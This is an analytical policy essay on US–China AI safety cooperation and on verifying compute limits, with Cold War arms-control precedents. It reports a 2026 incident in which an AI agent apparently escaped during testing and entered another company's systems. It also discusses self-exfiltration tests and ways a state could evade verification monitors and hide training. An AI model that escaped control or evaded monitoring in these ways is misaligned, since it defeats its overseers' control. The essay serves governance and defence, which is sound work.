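These ratings are expert judgements, which Bucknall and colleagues reached through argument and examples rather than measurement. They did not define what separates "minimal" from "moderate". The differences are also small. Verification research is rated half a step safer than evaluations on three of the risks and equally safe on the fourth.

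Part of that difference comes from how Bucknall and colleagues applied the scale. For verification research and protocols, they assumed that the partners would avoid sensitive topics. For evaluations, they included weapons and cyber tests, although they accept that rivals could test models for false or biased content without giving away secrets. If they had assumed the same caution for evaluations, some of that work would probably look about as safe as protocols. One candidate is research into whether a model scored well only because its training data contained the test questions. They also warn against treating the ratings as a reason to avoid the harder areas.

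They also deliberately left out benefits, so work in an area with a low rating is fairly safe to share but could still be of little use.

### Why protocols and verification research came out as easier

Protocols are easier because partners can draw on what both already know. They can also agree on outcomes and leave the methods to each side. For example, a rule that developers must be able to shut down any model they run doesn't require them to explain how. Several Western developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In China, 17 companies have signed voluntary safety commitments from a think tank under the industry ministry. The two countries could start by comparing these documents, then try to agree on when a model poses too much risk and what should happen next.

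The main danger with protocols is that states and companies push for standards that favour them. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors did the most to promote certain telecommunications standards internationally, and that the rules then gave them a justification for imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They consider such cases exceptional.

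Verification research develops ways to check claims that someone has already made. If a developer declares how much compute it used, a method for checking the figure doesn't improve the model, and the other side learns only whether the figure was true. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to discover something new. One exception is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, because it can uncover properties that the developers didn't know about.

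Rivals also have a reason to do this research together, since a government is more likely to trust a checking method that its own engineers helped to design. The partners could guard against backdoors by publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws. But the low ratings apply mostly to the research. Once inspectors enter a data centre, they may learn what hardware and security systems it has, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies again.

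The risk of sharing infrastructure depends on what is shared. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train harmful models, though this would be harder to hide there than on its own computers. Sharing software for testing models carries much less risk. An international network of AI safety institutes used two such programs, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, in a trial.

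### Why tests of dangerous abilities are sensitive

If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a cyberattack, the tester learns little about what a determined criminal could get out of it. Testers therefore use *elicitation*, techniques that bring out a model's best performance, such as special prompts or extra training. The same techniques also improve the model for other purposes. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns a good elicitation method for a cyber test can use it to get better attacks from its own model.

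The tests themselves are useful to an attacker too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a developer could use an evaluation of cyberattack ability to train that ability into a model. Even without training on the test, a developer building a dangerous system could use the scores to measure progress. Weapons tests add a further problem, because whoever marks an answer about a chemical weapon has to know the correct one.

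Guest and Williams separated tests of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, from tests of evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer does not control. They thought tests of evasive capabilities were safer to share, because a state would struggle to use a model that escapes its control as a weapon against others. They still saw some risk, because methods for testing whether a model can act independently may also help people build better AI agents.

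The incidents of 2026 make this distinction harder to rely on. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent both evaded its developer's controls and intruded on another company. From a test that could have predicted the escape, a rival might also have learned something about the intrusion.

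Rivals could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing how well their monitoring software performs. Developers use this software to watch a model at work and catch dangerous behaviour. According to Bucknall and colleagues, such comparisons do not seem to carry the same risks as testing the models directly.

### An incident definition and a cyberattack test compared

American and Chinese officials could try to agree on a definition of an AI incident. They might define it as any event in which an AI system enters a network without the owner's permission, or keeps running after its operator tries to stop it. They would also set a threshold of harm and list what a report must contain, such as the time, the systems affected and whether the AI is still active. None of this requires access to a model or teaches anyone how to build one. The risk is that either side could press for wording that exempts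 its own spies or covers only the accidents the other is likely to have.

Now suppose engineers from both countries test whether an American model can break into a copy of a power company's network.

1. They build the copy. To make it realistic they include real equipment and real flaws, so each team sees some of what the other knows about attacking and defending a power grid.
2. They remove the model's refusals, give it hacking tools and try different prompts until it performs as well as it can. The Chinese engineers could repeat these steps on a Chinese model.
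3. They score its attempts. Anyone who keeps the tasks and the scoring program can train another model on them.
4. They read the results, which show Beijing how good the American model is at attacking and which defences stopped it.

The visiting engineers also need some access to the model and could try to tamper with it or copy it. The test therefore involves all four risks, whereas the definition involves hardly any.

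The two governments could also coordinate instead of collaborating, with each testing its own models by agreed rules and keeping its test tasks to itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to have something similar in mind. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he said in November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. However, each government would have to take the other's word for the results or find a way to verify them.

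A definition is useful only when someone reports an incident under it, and a report reveals more than the definition does. If an agent escaped during a test, a full account would reveal what the developer was testing, what the agent managed to do and which safeguard failed. Guest and Williams worried about this kind of disclosure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a general agenda for the AI security field, suggests ways to limit it. Participants would decide beforehand which incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities to share and what to leave out, restrict who sees each report and how they may use it, and prioritize speed over completeness. Two rivals could begin with a short warning that an agent has escaped, and explain the cause later or not at all.

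In their April 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues saw a common definition of "incident" mainly as groundwork for national monitoring systems that could work together. The agent incidents of 2026 gave it a more urgent use. If an American AI agent got into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to persuade Beijing quickly that the intrusion was not an attack. Xiao proposes that both governments start by naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, but an investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings do not cover such emergency warnings.

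### Model security and non-state groups

Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, its trained parameters, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work on standards for protecting weights, including encryption designed for large models and ways for outsiders to confirm that protections are in place without seeing the weights. Each company would keep its own defences secret because, as Guest and Williams explain, detailed knowledge of them could help someone bypass them.

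There is some sign that both countries want this. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found common ground on the theft of model weights, but only moderate overlap on evaluations. But a government can worry about theft of its own country's models while hoping that its spies will steal the other's. The documents are therefore better evidence that both countries fear theft than that they want both sides' models to be secure.

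The two countries have a clearer shared interest in stopping criminals and terrorists, who threaten both. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says preventing misuse by non-state groups is perhaps the most promising area and would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons. For example, the two governments could agree on which types of critical infrastructure need protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

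Security standards would do little here if a capable model's weights were already public, as with China's near-frontier open-weight models, because criminals would not need to steal them. In 2024 Guest and Williams were unsure how far Beijing would go to keep AI from spreading. The Chinese government had expressed concern about terrorist and criminal misuse, but its Global AI Governance Initiative stressed every country's equal right to develop and use AI. Xiao reports that Xi called for preventing "malicious use" in a speech in July 2026. The speech does not settle whether Beijing would restrict open releases.

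The two governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, as Guest and Williams point out, and few Americans would call it misuse to get a model to break that rule. A filter that an American company shares to block instructions for making weapons might also help a Chinese company block political speech.

### Rankings by value and feasibility

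Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, offers some of the evidence on benefits that Bucknall and colleagues left out. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve topics from 1 to 5 for their value in reducing serious risks and for the chance that official talks would make progress on them. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work. Four topics had the best combined scores:

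- the risk that models help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state groups
- nuclear risk

The former officials were much less hopeful than the others. They gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. The exact order of the topics deserves little weight, because the panel was small and drawn from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, and all the former officials were American.

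Weapons are near the top of Kimmel's list, and Bucknall and colleagues rate them among the most sensitive subjects. The two results are compatible, because a government can describe a threat or explain its controls on models without handing over its weapons tests. Kimmel would start with exchanges of information that require little from either side and move on to technical cooperation, and the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe would grow with each step.

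Xiao's order is different again. In Xiao's view, questions such as child protection and the effect of AI on jobs may be the least politically sensitive, and so the easiest way to show goodwill. Xiao also sees room for a joint technical group on evaluation methods, incident reporting and responsible release. Xiao considers the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse by non-state groups political, since experts already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial dialogues. Bucknall and colleagues' ratings don't include political obstacles to starting work, because they cover only what could go wrong once it has started.

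Some scientists are more optimistic about evaluations. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both include certain risk evaluations, verification mechanisms and risk-management standards among the "areas of mutual interest" that competitors could share. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. The comparison fits companies better than governments, since the two manufacturers' home countries are allies.

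Under other proposals, governments would share the information that Guest and Williams wanted experts to protect. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. Guest and Williams objected only to leaks that a government had not approved, so their objection does not apply to a deliberate exchange. Such an exchange would help each side see whether the other was close to a dangerous system. In a close race, however, the leader might respond by dropping precautions to stay ahead, as in the "Racing to the Precipice" model.

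### The case for protecting the lead

Some American analysts think that even safety cooperation would reduce the United States' lead. RAND gives the example of *interpretability* research, the study of how models work internally in order to make them safer. In a few cases, its discoveries have inspired model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Efficient designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers, because export controls limit their supply of chips.

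One answer is that China's researchers will find most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That reply is somewhat persuasive, because the American lead is itself only months long.

RAND advises that the United States may do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk-management frameworks, danger thresholds and incident reporting. This would exclude much of the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues rate as low-risk. The United States could still benefit, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting when RAND wrote, and American officials could learn from how it had worked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly separates development from monitoring. It proposes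 keeping China out of a US-led project to build frontier models but letting that project share information with rivals, as happens under arms control agreements.

Guest and Williams looked instead for technical work that makes models safer without making them much more useful. They suggested methods to stop AI systems from seeking power, methods to detect abnormal behaviour, and research on how separate AI systems interact. Interactions between simple trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in financial markets, and no developer can prevent such failures alone. But they expected many safety insights to improve a rival's capabilities at least a little.

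Choosing topics carefully does not answer every objection to talks. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that expects Beijing to use talks to stall while conceding little, and that cites poor enforcement of earlier cyber and trade commitments. Chinese officials may also mean something different by words such as "secure" and "controllable". Kimmel grants these points but argues that the most contentious issues, such as export controls, can stay in other channels, leaving the talks to focus on dangers both countries want to avoid. Sullivan (2026), who was President Biden's national security adviser, goes further in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, arguing that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the risks.

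RAND also worries that if China's systems become more reliable, its armed forces may use them in more places, including some where they are still not reliable enough. American officials once refused to share nuclear safety devices with Pakistan for a similar reason, fearing that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness. The worry applies even to some non-technical cooperation. It is weakest for a warning about an escaped agent, which doesn't make weapons more reliable, and strongest for methods that make AI systems more reliable in general.

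## Methods for checking a rival's claims about its AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, confirming that a developer's declarations about its computing are true and within the rules, and confirming that the developer has left nothing out. The RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only large-scale work, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. Because transparency can compromise security, most of the methods try to do this without exposing models, data or code.

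### Checking a training run

Proposed limits on training usually cap the number of basic arithmetic operations, or *FLOP*, that chips carry out during a run. Suppose the two governments set the cap at 10²⁵ FLOP and a Chinese developer declares that its new model stayed below it. An inspectorate that both governments trust could check the claim in six steps:

1. China declares its AI chips, with the serial number and location of each.
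2. The inspectors compare this list with chipmakers' production and sales records. They then visit a random sample of the chips to confirm the serial numbers and look for signs of tampering.
3. The developer keeps a log as it trains the model. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps, so the developer divides the run into segments, saves a snapshot of the weights at the start and end of each, and records the data it used in between. It also gives the inspectors a *hash* of each snapshot, a short code computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the weights, but a changed file would have a different hash, so the developer cannot swap the snapshot later.
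4. Once they have the hashes, the inspectors draw segments at random. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking the integrity of scientific work, takes its random numbers from a source that does not exist until the hashes are in. The developer therefore cannot know in advance which segments need to be honest.
5. The inspectors load the snapshot from the start of each chosen segment, repeat the training on the same data, and compare the result with the snapshot from the end. The two may differ slightly, because different hardware can round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a similar check for customers of AI companies, accepts differences below a set tolerance.
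6. The inspectors add up the operations in all the segments and compare the total with the cap.

The reruns could take place in a small data centre that both governments have vetted and that releases only the verdict, so the inspectors would never see the model.

Even if this run passes, the developer may have carried out another on the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) addresses this through *compute accounting*, in which the operator of a data centre shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time that a violation could not fit in the rest. For example, a site that can perform 10²⁶ operations a year would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵.

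### The chance of catching a false record

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of the training segments are false and inspectors check *n* segments at random, the chance that they find none of the false ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false, inspectors who check 300 segments have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all, and so about a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, those 300 checks would repeat only 3% of the training.

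False segments are much harder to find when they are rarer. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. A developer might fit all its undeclared training into a single segment, in which the weights change far more than the declared steps could explain. If that segment is one of 10,000, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore benefit from rerunning the segments with the largest weight changes as well as the random ones.

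The formula also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it does so only half the time, 300 checks at *f* = 1% have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, instead of 95%.

The biggest gap in these checks is undeclared chips. If the developer trains a second model on them, inspectors will not find any of that run's segments however many they check, because they sample only from declared chips.

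### Shavit's 2023 proposal

The idea of logging AI training on the chips themselves dates back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the weights in the chip's memory and store a hash of them. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the matching transcripts. A state with unlimited physical access to a chip could break its security, but Shavit expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see.

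Shavit used a version of the detection formula to work out how many chips to inspect. A run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 such chips, inspectors have to examine 771 a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. In a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast, they would have to examine 232,000 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would double the number of inspectors if Shavit's other assumptions held.

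Some of the problems Shavit described in 2023 remain difficult. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. And once a developer has finished a forbidden model, anyone who has the weights can copy them without detection.

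### Monitoring declared data centres

Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement by itself, so if one failed, the others could still do so. The table compares the main methods, along with inspections and satellite images.

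| Method | What it can establish | What the inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspections | Declared chips exist, are in the right place and show no tampering | The site's layout, hardware and security | Possible now if the host agrees |
| On-chip reporting | Which programs and models the chips ran | Very little if the chip's security holds, potentially everything if it fails | Early versions on sale, probably too easy for a state to hack |
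| Network taps | What data passed between chips or left the site | Hashes at first, then selected data, ideally inside a trusted facility | Designs and early pilots |
| Power sensors on chips | Whether activity matches the declared work | When the chips are busy and with what type of work | Laboratory tests |
| Satellite images | A large data centre exists | Its location and approximate size | Works now for large sites |
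| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Whatever staff disclose, which may include unrelated secrets | Soonest available, with uncertain results |

The two governments would have to decide who carries out inspections. Uppsala University (2026) found that under past agreements, states most often inspected each other directly. In other cases they created a new organisation or gave the job to an existing one. An owner unwilling to let foreigners into a data centre could send the sampled servers to a neutral site, as Shavit suggested.

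On-chip reporting depends on two features. *Secure boot* ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could include software that logs the chip's activity. *Confidential computing* lets two parties feed encrypted material into a program they have both approved, which releases only the result. A US inspector could run a secret test on a secret Chinese model without either side seeing the other's material. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted safety evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation.

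Governments would need much better security than today's chips provide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip confidential computing needs more research before a treaty could rely on it. It also cites a finding that existing versions did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. China would have further reason to doubt a chip's reports if an American company made the chip, especially if China suspected that the US could disable it. Some US proposals have probably increased this distrust. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require advanced American chips to confirm their location, and licensing schemes under which a chip stops working without a valid licence.

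Network taps avoid this problem because they sit outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world hash everything that passes. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of an undeclared run out of the building. Passive fibre splitters copy the signal, so neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

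Power sensors have the most detailed test results. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only from permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes in which training was hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Two earlier tests that Kimpson cites instead taught software to recognise training. That software was right 97% to 98% of the time, but in some cases it caught fewer than half of the samples disguised in ways that were new to it.

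Kimpson also found a serious weakness in the monitor. If an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor can learn to treat training as permitted and later miss it without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor on known training runs. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards, and did not test disguises adapted to the detector. The experiment is good evidence that the signal exists, but much weaker evidence that inspectors could monitor training in a large data centre run by a determined state.

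Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. Baker and his co-authors point out that the value of both methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret project with thousands of staff is more likely to be exposed than one with fifty, but anyone who reported their own government's project would take a great personal risk.

### Finding undeclared data centres

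Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden computing capacity the most likely point of failure. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar limit because many factories and other businesses also draw a steady load.

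All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator who tried might conceal 10,000 chips, and they cannot rule out 100,000, although that would be difficult.

Whether a hidden site matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training compute. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another proposal would ban runs above 10²⁵, and two others would ban runs above 10²⁷. The table uses Shavit's figure for the H100 to estimate the minimum time a hidden site would need to reach each limit. A real training run would take longer, because chips never run at full speed throughout.

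| Hidden H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

Satellites alone could therefore verify compliance with a limit of 10²⁷ fairly well, at least if the operator makes little effort to hide. They would be almost useless for a limit of 10²⁴, because a site too small for them to recognise could exceed it in under two weeks.

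Tracking chips from the factory would close much of this gap for new chips. Inspectors could follow production closely because so few companies make advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Older chips are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but roughly a million would still be unaccounted for.

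### Whether verification can be ready in time

The most confident estimate, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is that governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The report proposes installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could analyse the records in private. According to the report, verifying rules for weapons and mobile devices would take longer or prove impossible, mainly for political reasons.

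Baker and his co-authors outline a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until research makes substantial progress. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter version of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that today's chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. It also warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A verified test result would then prove that a model had passed a test without proving that it was safe. This problem affects rules about what a model can do more than rules about how much compute went into it.

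Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature for a treaty, but it names no official or document, so it is weak evidence of policy. Others want Washington to speed up the work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

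Some pilots have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its attempt to combine network taps and reruns on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and will publish failures as well as successes, which should make its results more informative than a company's demonstration. Both companies have a commercial interest in the technology. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries accept will take more research and testing.

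The available cost estimates cover only parts of a system. Shavit's estimate of 232 inspectors leaves out the cost of new chips and secure data centres, and Cankaya and his co-authors priced a demonstration device, which is far cheaper than equipping every large site. Much of the delay would probably come from installation and negotiation. Inspectors could start visiting sites and interviewing staff well before the chip-based methods were ready, but governments would have to accept more intrusion for the same assurance.

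War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that better technology may not solve the problem of verification. As AI gets better at analysing inspection data, it will detect more violations, but it will also infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state may respond by restricting access, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand more inspection. Washington and Beijing would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as Washington and Moscow had to in their 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban.

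### Efficiency gains and distributed training

A compute limit restricts dangerous abilities only indirectly, and it restricts them less as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After seven years, a model that once took 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take less than 10²⁵. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in about nine days instead of three years. The governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites.

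Baker and his co-authors accept that a fixed limit on compute cannot hold back an ability forever. They think verification should concentrate on the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This aim is more modest than a permanent ban, and efficiency gains undermine it much less as long as the most capable models still require the most compute. *An International Agreement* proposes restricting research as well, to gain more time. Such a rule would be much harder to check, because an algorithm is far easier to hide than a data centre.

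If distributed training lets developers train one model across many sites with only slow connections between them, a state could replace one visible site of 10,000 chips with ten inconspicuous ones. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect such methods to make consumer chips more useful, and most proposals do not track those. However, ten sites need more staff and equipment than one, and a steady flow of data between them, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more to find. Distributed training therefore weakens satellite monitoring more than it weakens a system that combines several kinds of monitoring.

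### What rivals can agree without verification

Some agreements hardly need checking, because each side benefits from keeping its promise or loses little if the other breaks it. Warnings about escaped AI agents are one example, since the country an agent came from would not want the intrusion mistaken for an attack. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments planned in November to work on such warnings and on sharing methods for testing advanced systems. The emergency mechanism they had discussed in September was not yet operating. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety work, helped by limited exchanges about new threats and good practices. Poor advice would do little harm, because the country receiving it could ignore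 it.

*Proving the Negative* considers an agreement to give advance notice of large training runs weaker than a cap, since both sides could go on developing AI and would lose only some ability to surprise each other. But a government that expected a lasting advantage from a secret run would have reason not to give notice, so even this agreement would need some monitoring.

Governments can also make promises that nobody can check. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work. Such a pledge can still guide each country's armed forces and give diplomats something to build on. But it gives neither government grounds to relax its defences, because a weapon that waits for human approval may look identical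 from outside to one that doesn't.

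## Cold War cases: shared safety technology and non-aligned states in arms control

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about a way to stop soldiers from setting off nuclear weapons without orders. This is probably the closest precedent for sharing AI safety methods with a rival, because the Americans hoped to protect themselves by making their enemy's weapons safer.

### Permissive action links

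A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code. The United States first wanted PALs because of its allies. It had spread nuclear weapons across NATO bases in Europe, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". In June 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American troops, according to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

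A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war as easily as a rogue American one, so American officials openly described the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons and encouraged Moscow to adopt something similar. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, did so in a speech in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans did not share their engineering designs. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure influenced that decision.

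*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares this case with three later ones involving China, Pakistan and Russia. His explanation depends on how complex the technology is. The idea that a weapon should have a coded lock is simple enough to explain in a speech. But later PALs were built deep into the warhead, so an engineer who explained them fully might also reveal how the warhead worked or how to get around the lock. Complex devices also require *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that engineers pick up by working together and cannot easily write down. Ding argues that rivals can transfer such technology only if their scientists have worked together enough to pass on this skill without revealing related secrets.

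Russia is his example of success. American and Russian weapons laboratories began working together soon after the Soviet collapse, and a 1994 agreement let them exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. Contacts between American and Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s but were much more limited, and the United States did not share PALs. Those contacts broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage. Pakistan received equipment and training to protect its weapons after 2001, but no PALs. The Americans worried about readiness, and Pakistani officials had reason to fear that a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

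These four cases fit Ding's explanation, but they also fit a simpler one. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and already had a huge arsenal, so the United States had less to lose by helping it than by helping China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory until 1997, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety, and was eager to learn from the United States, which led in all three. Exchanges between such unequal partners raise the problem of relative gains, however well the scientists know each other. Ding's comparison can show that contact between experts helped, but four cases are too few to separate the effect of that contact from the effect of politics.

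Even so, RAND draws the practical lesson from the PAL case that contact between specialists now may make cooperation possible later, when the need is greater. Such contact has become scarce in the nuclear field. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has derailed official US–China engagement on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at a centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

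If Ding is right, the two governments could share simple AI safety ideas without much preparation. A rule that people must be able to shut down any running model resembles the idea of a coded lock. Methods for keeping a capable model under control are more like the later PALs, because they involve a lot of tacit knowledge and may reveal how the model works.

### The eight-nation memorandum of 1962

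A country that installs PALs benefits whether or not its rival does. Under a ban on nuclear tests, however, a country that keeps its promise may fall behind one that tests in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than thirty years about how to detect cheating, and states outside their alliances took part from early on.

In March 1962 the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee met in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairs. France stayed away, so seventeen states attended. Eight of them belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Diplomats called these eight the non-aligned members, although some, such as Sweden, were not in the Non-Aligned Movement, which had held its first summit in Belgrade in 1961.

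The talks were already deadlocked. In an April 1962 statement, published by The American Presidency Project, the United States and Britain insisted on an "objective international system" to check compliance, and complained that the Soviet Union had accepted the principle for nearly three years before dropping it. The Soviet government replied that such controls would be cover for a "wide-spread network of espionage", another example of the transparency–security trade-off. The Western side answered that years of compromise had produced enough safeguards to stop inspectors from spying, but Moscow was not reassured.

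On 16 April the eight states offered a compromise, known as the Joint Memorandum. *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* (Zorin and Dean, 1962) includes the Soviet government's summary of it. Each country's own observation posts would watch for explosions, and a small international commission of scientists would analyse the data. If a suspicious event occurred, the commission might visit the site. The Soviets took this to mean that each state would decide for itself whether to invite the scientists. The Americans called that a misreading, since a state that had tested in secret would never invite them.

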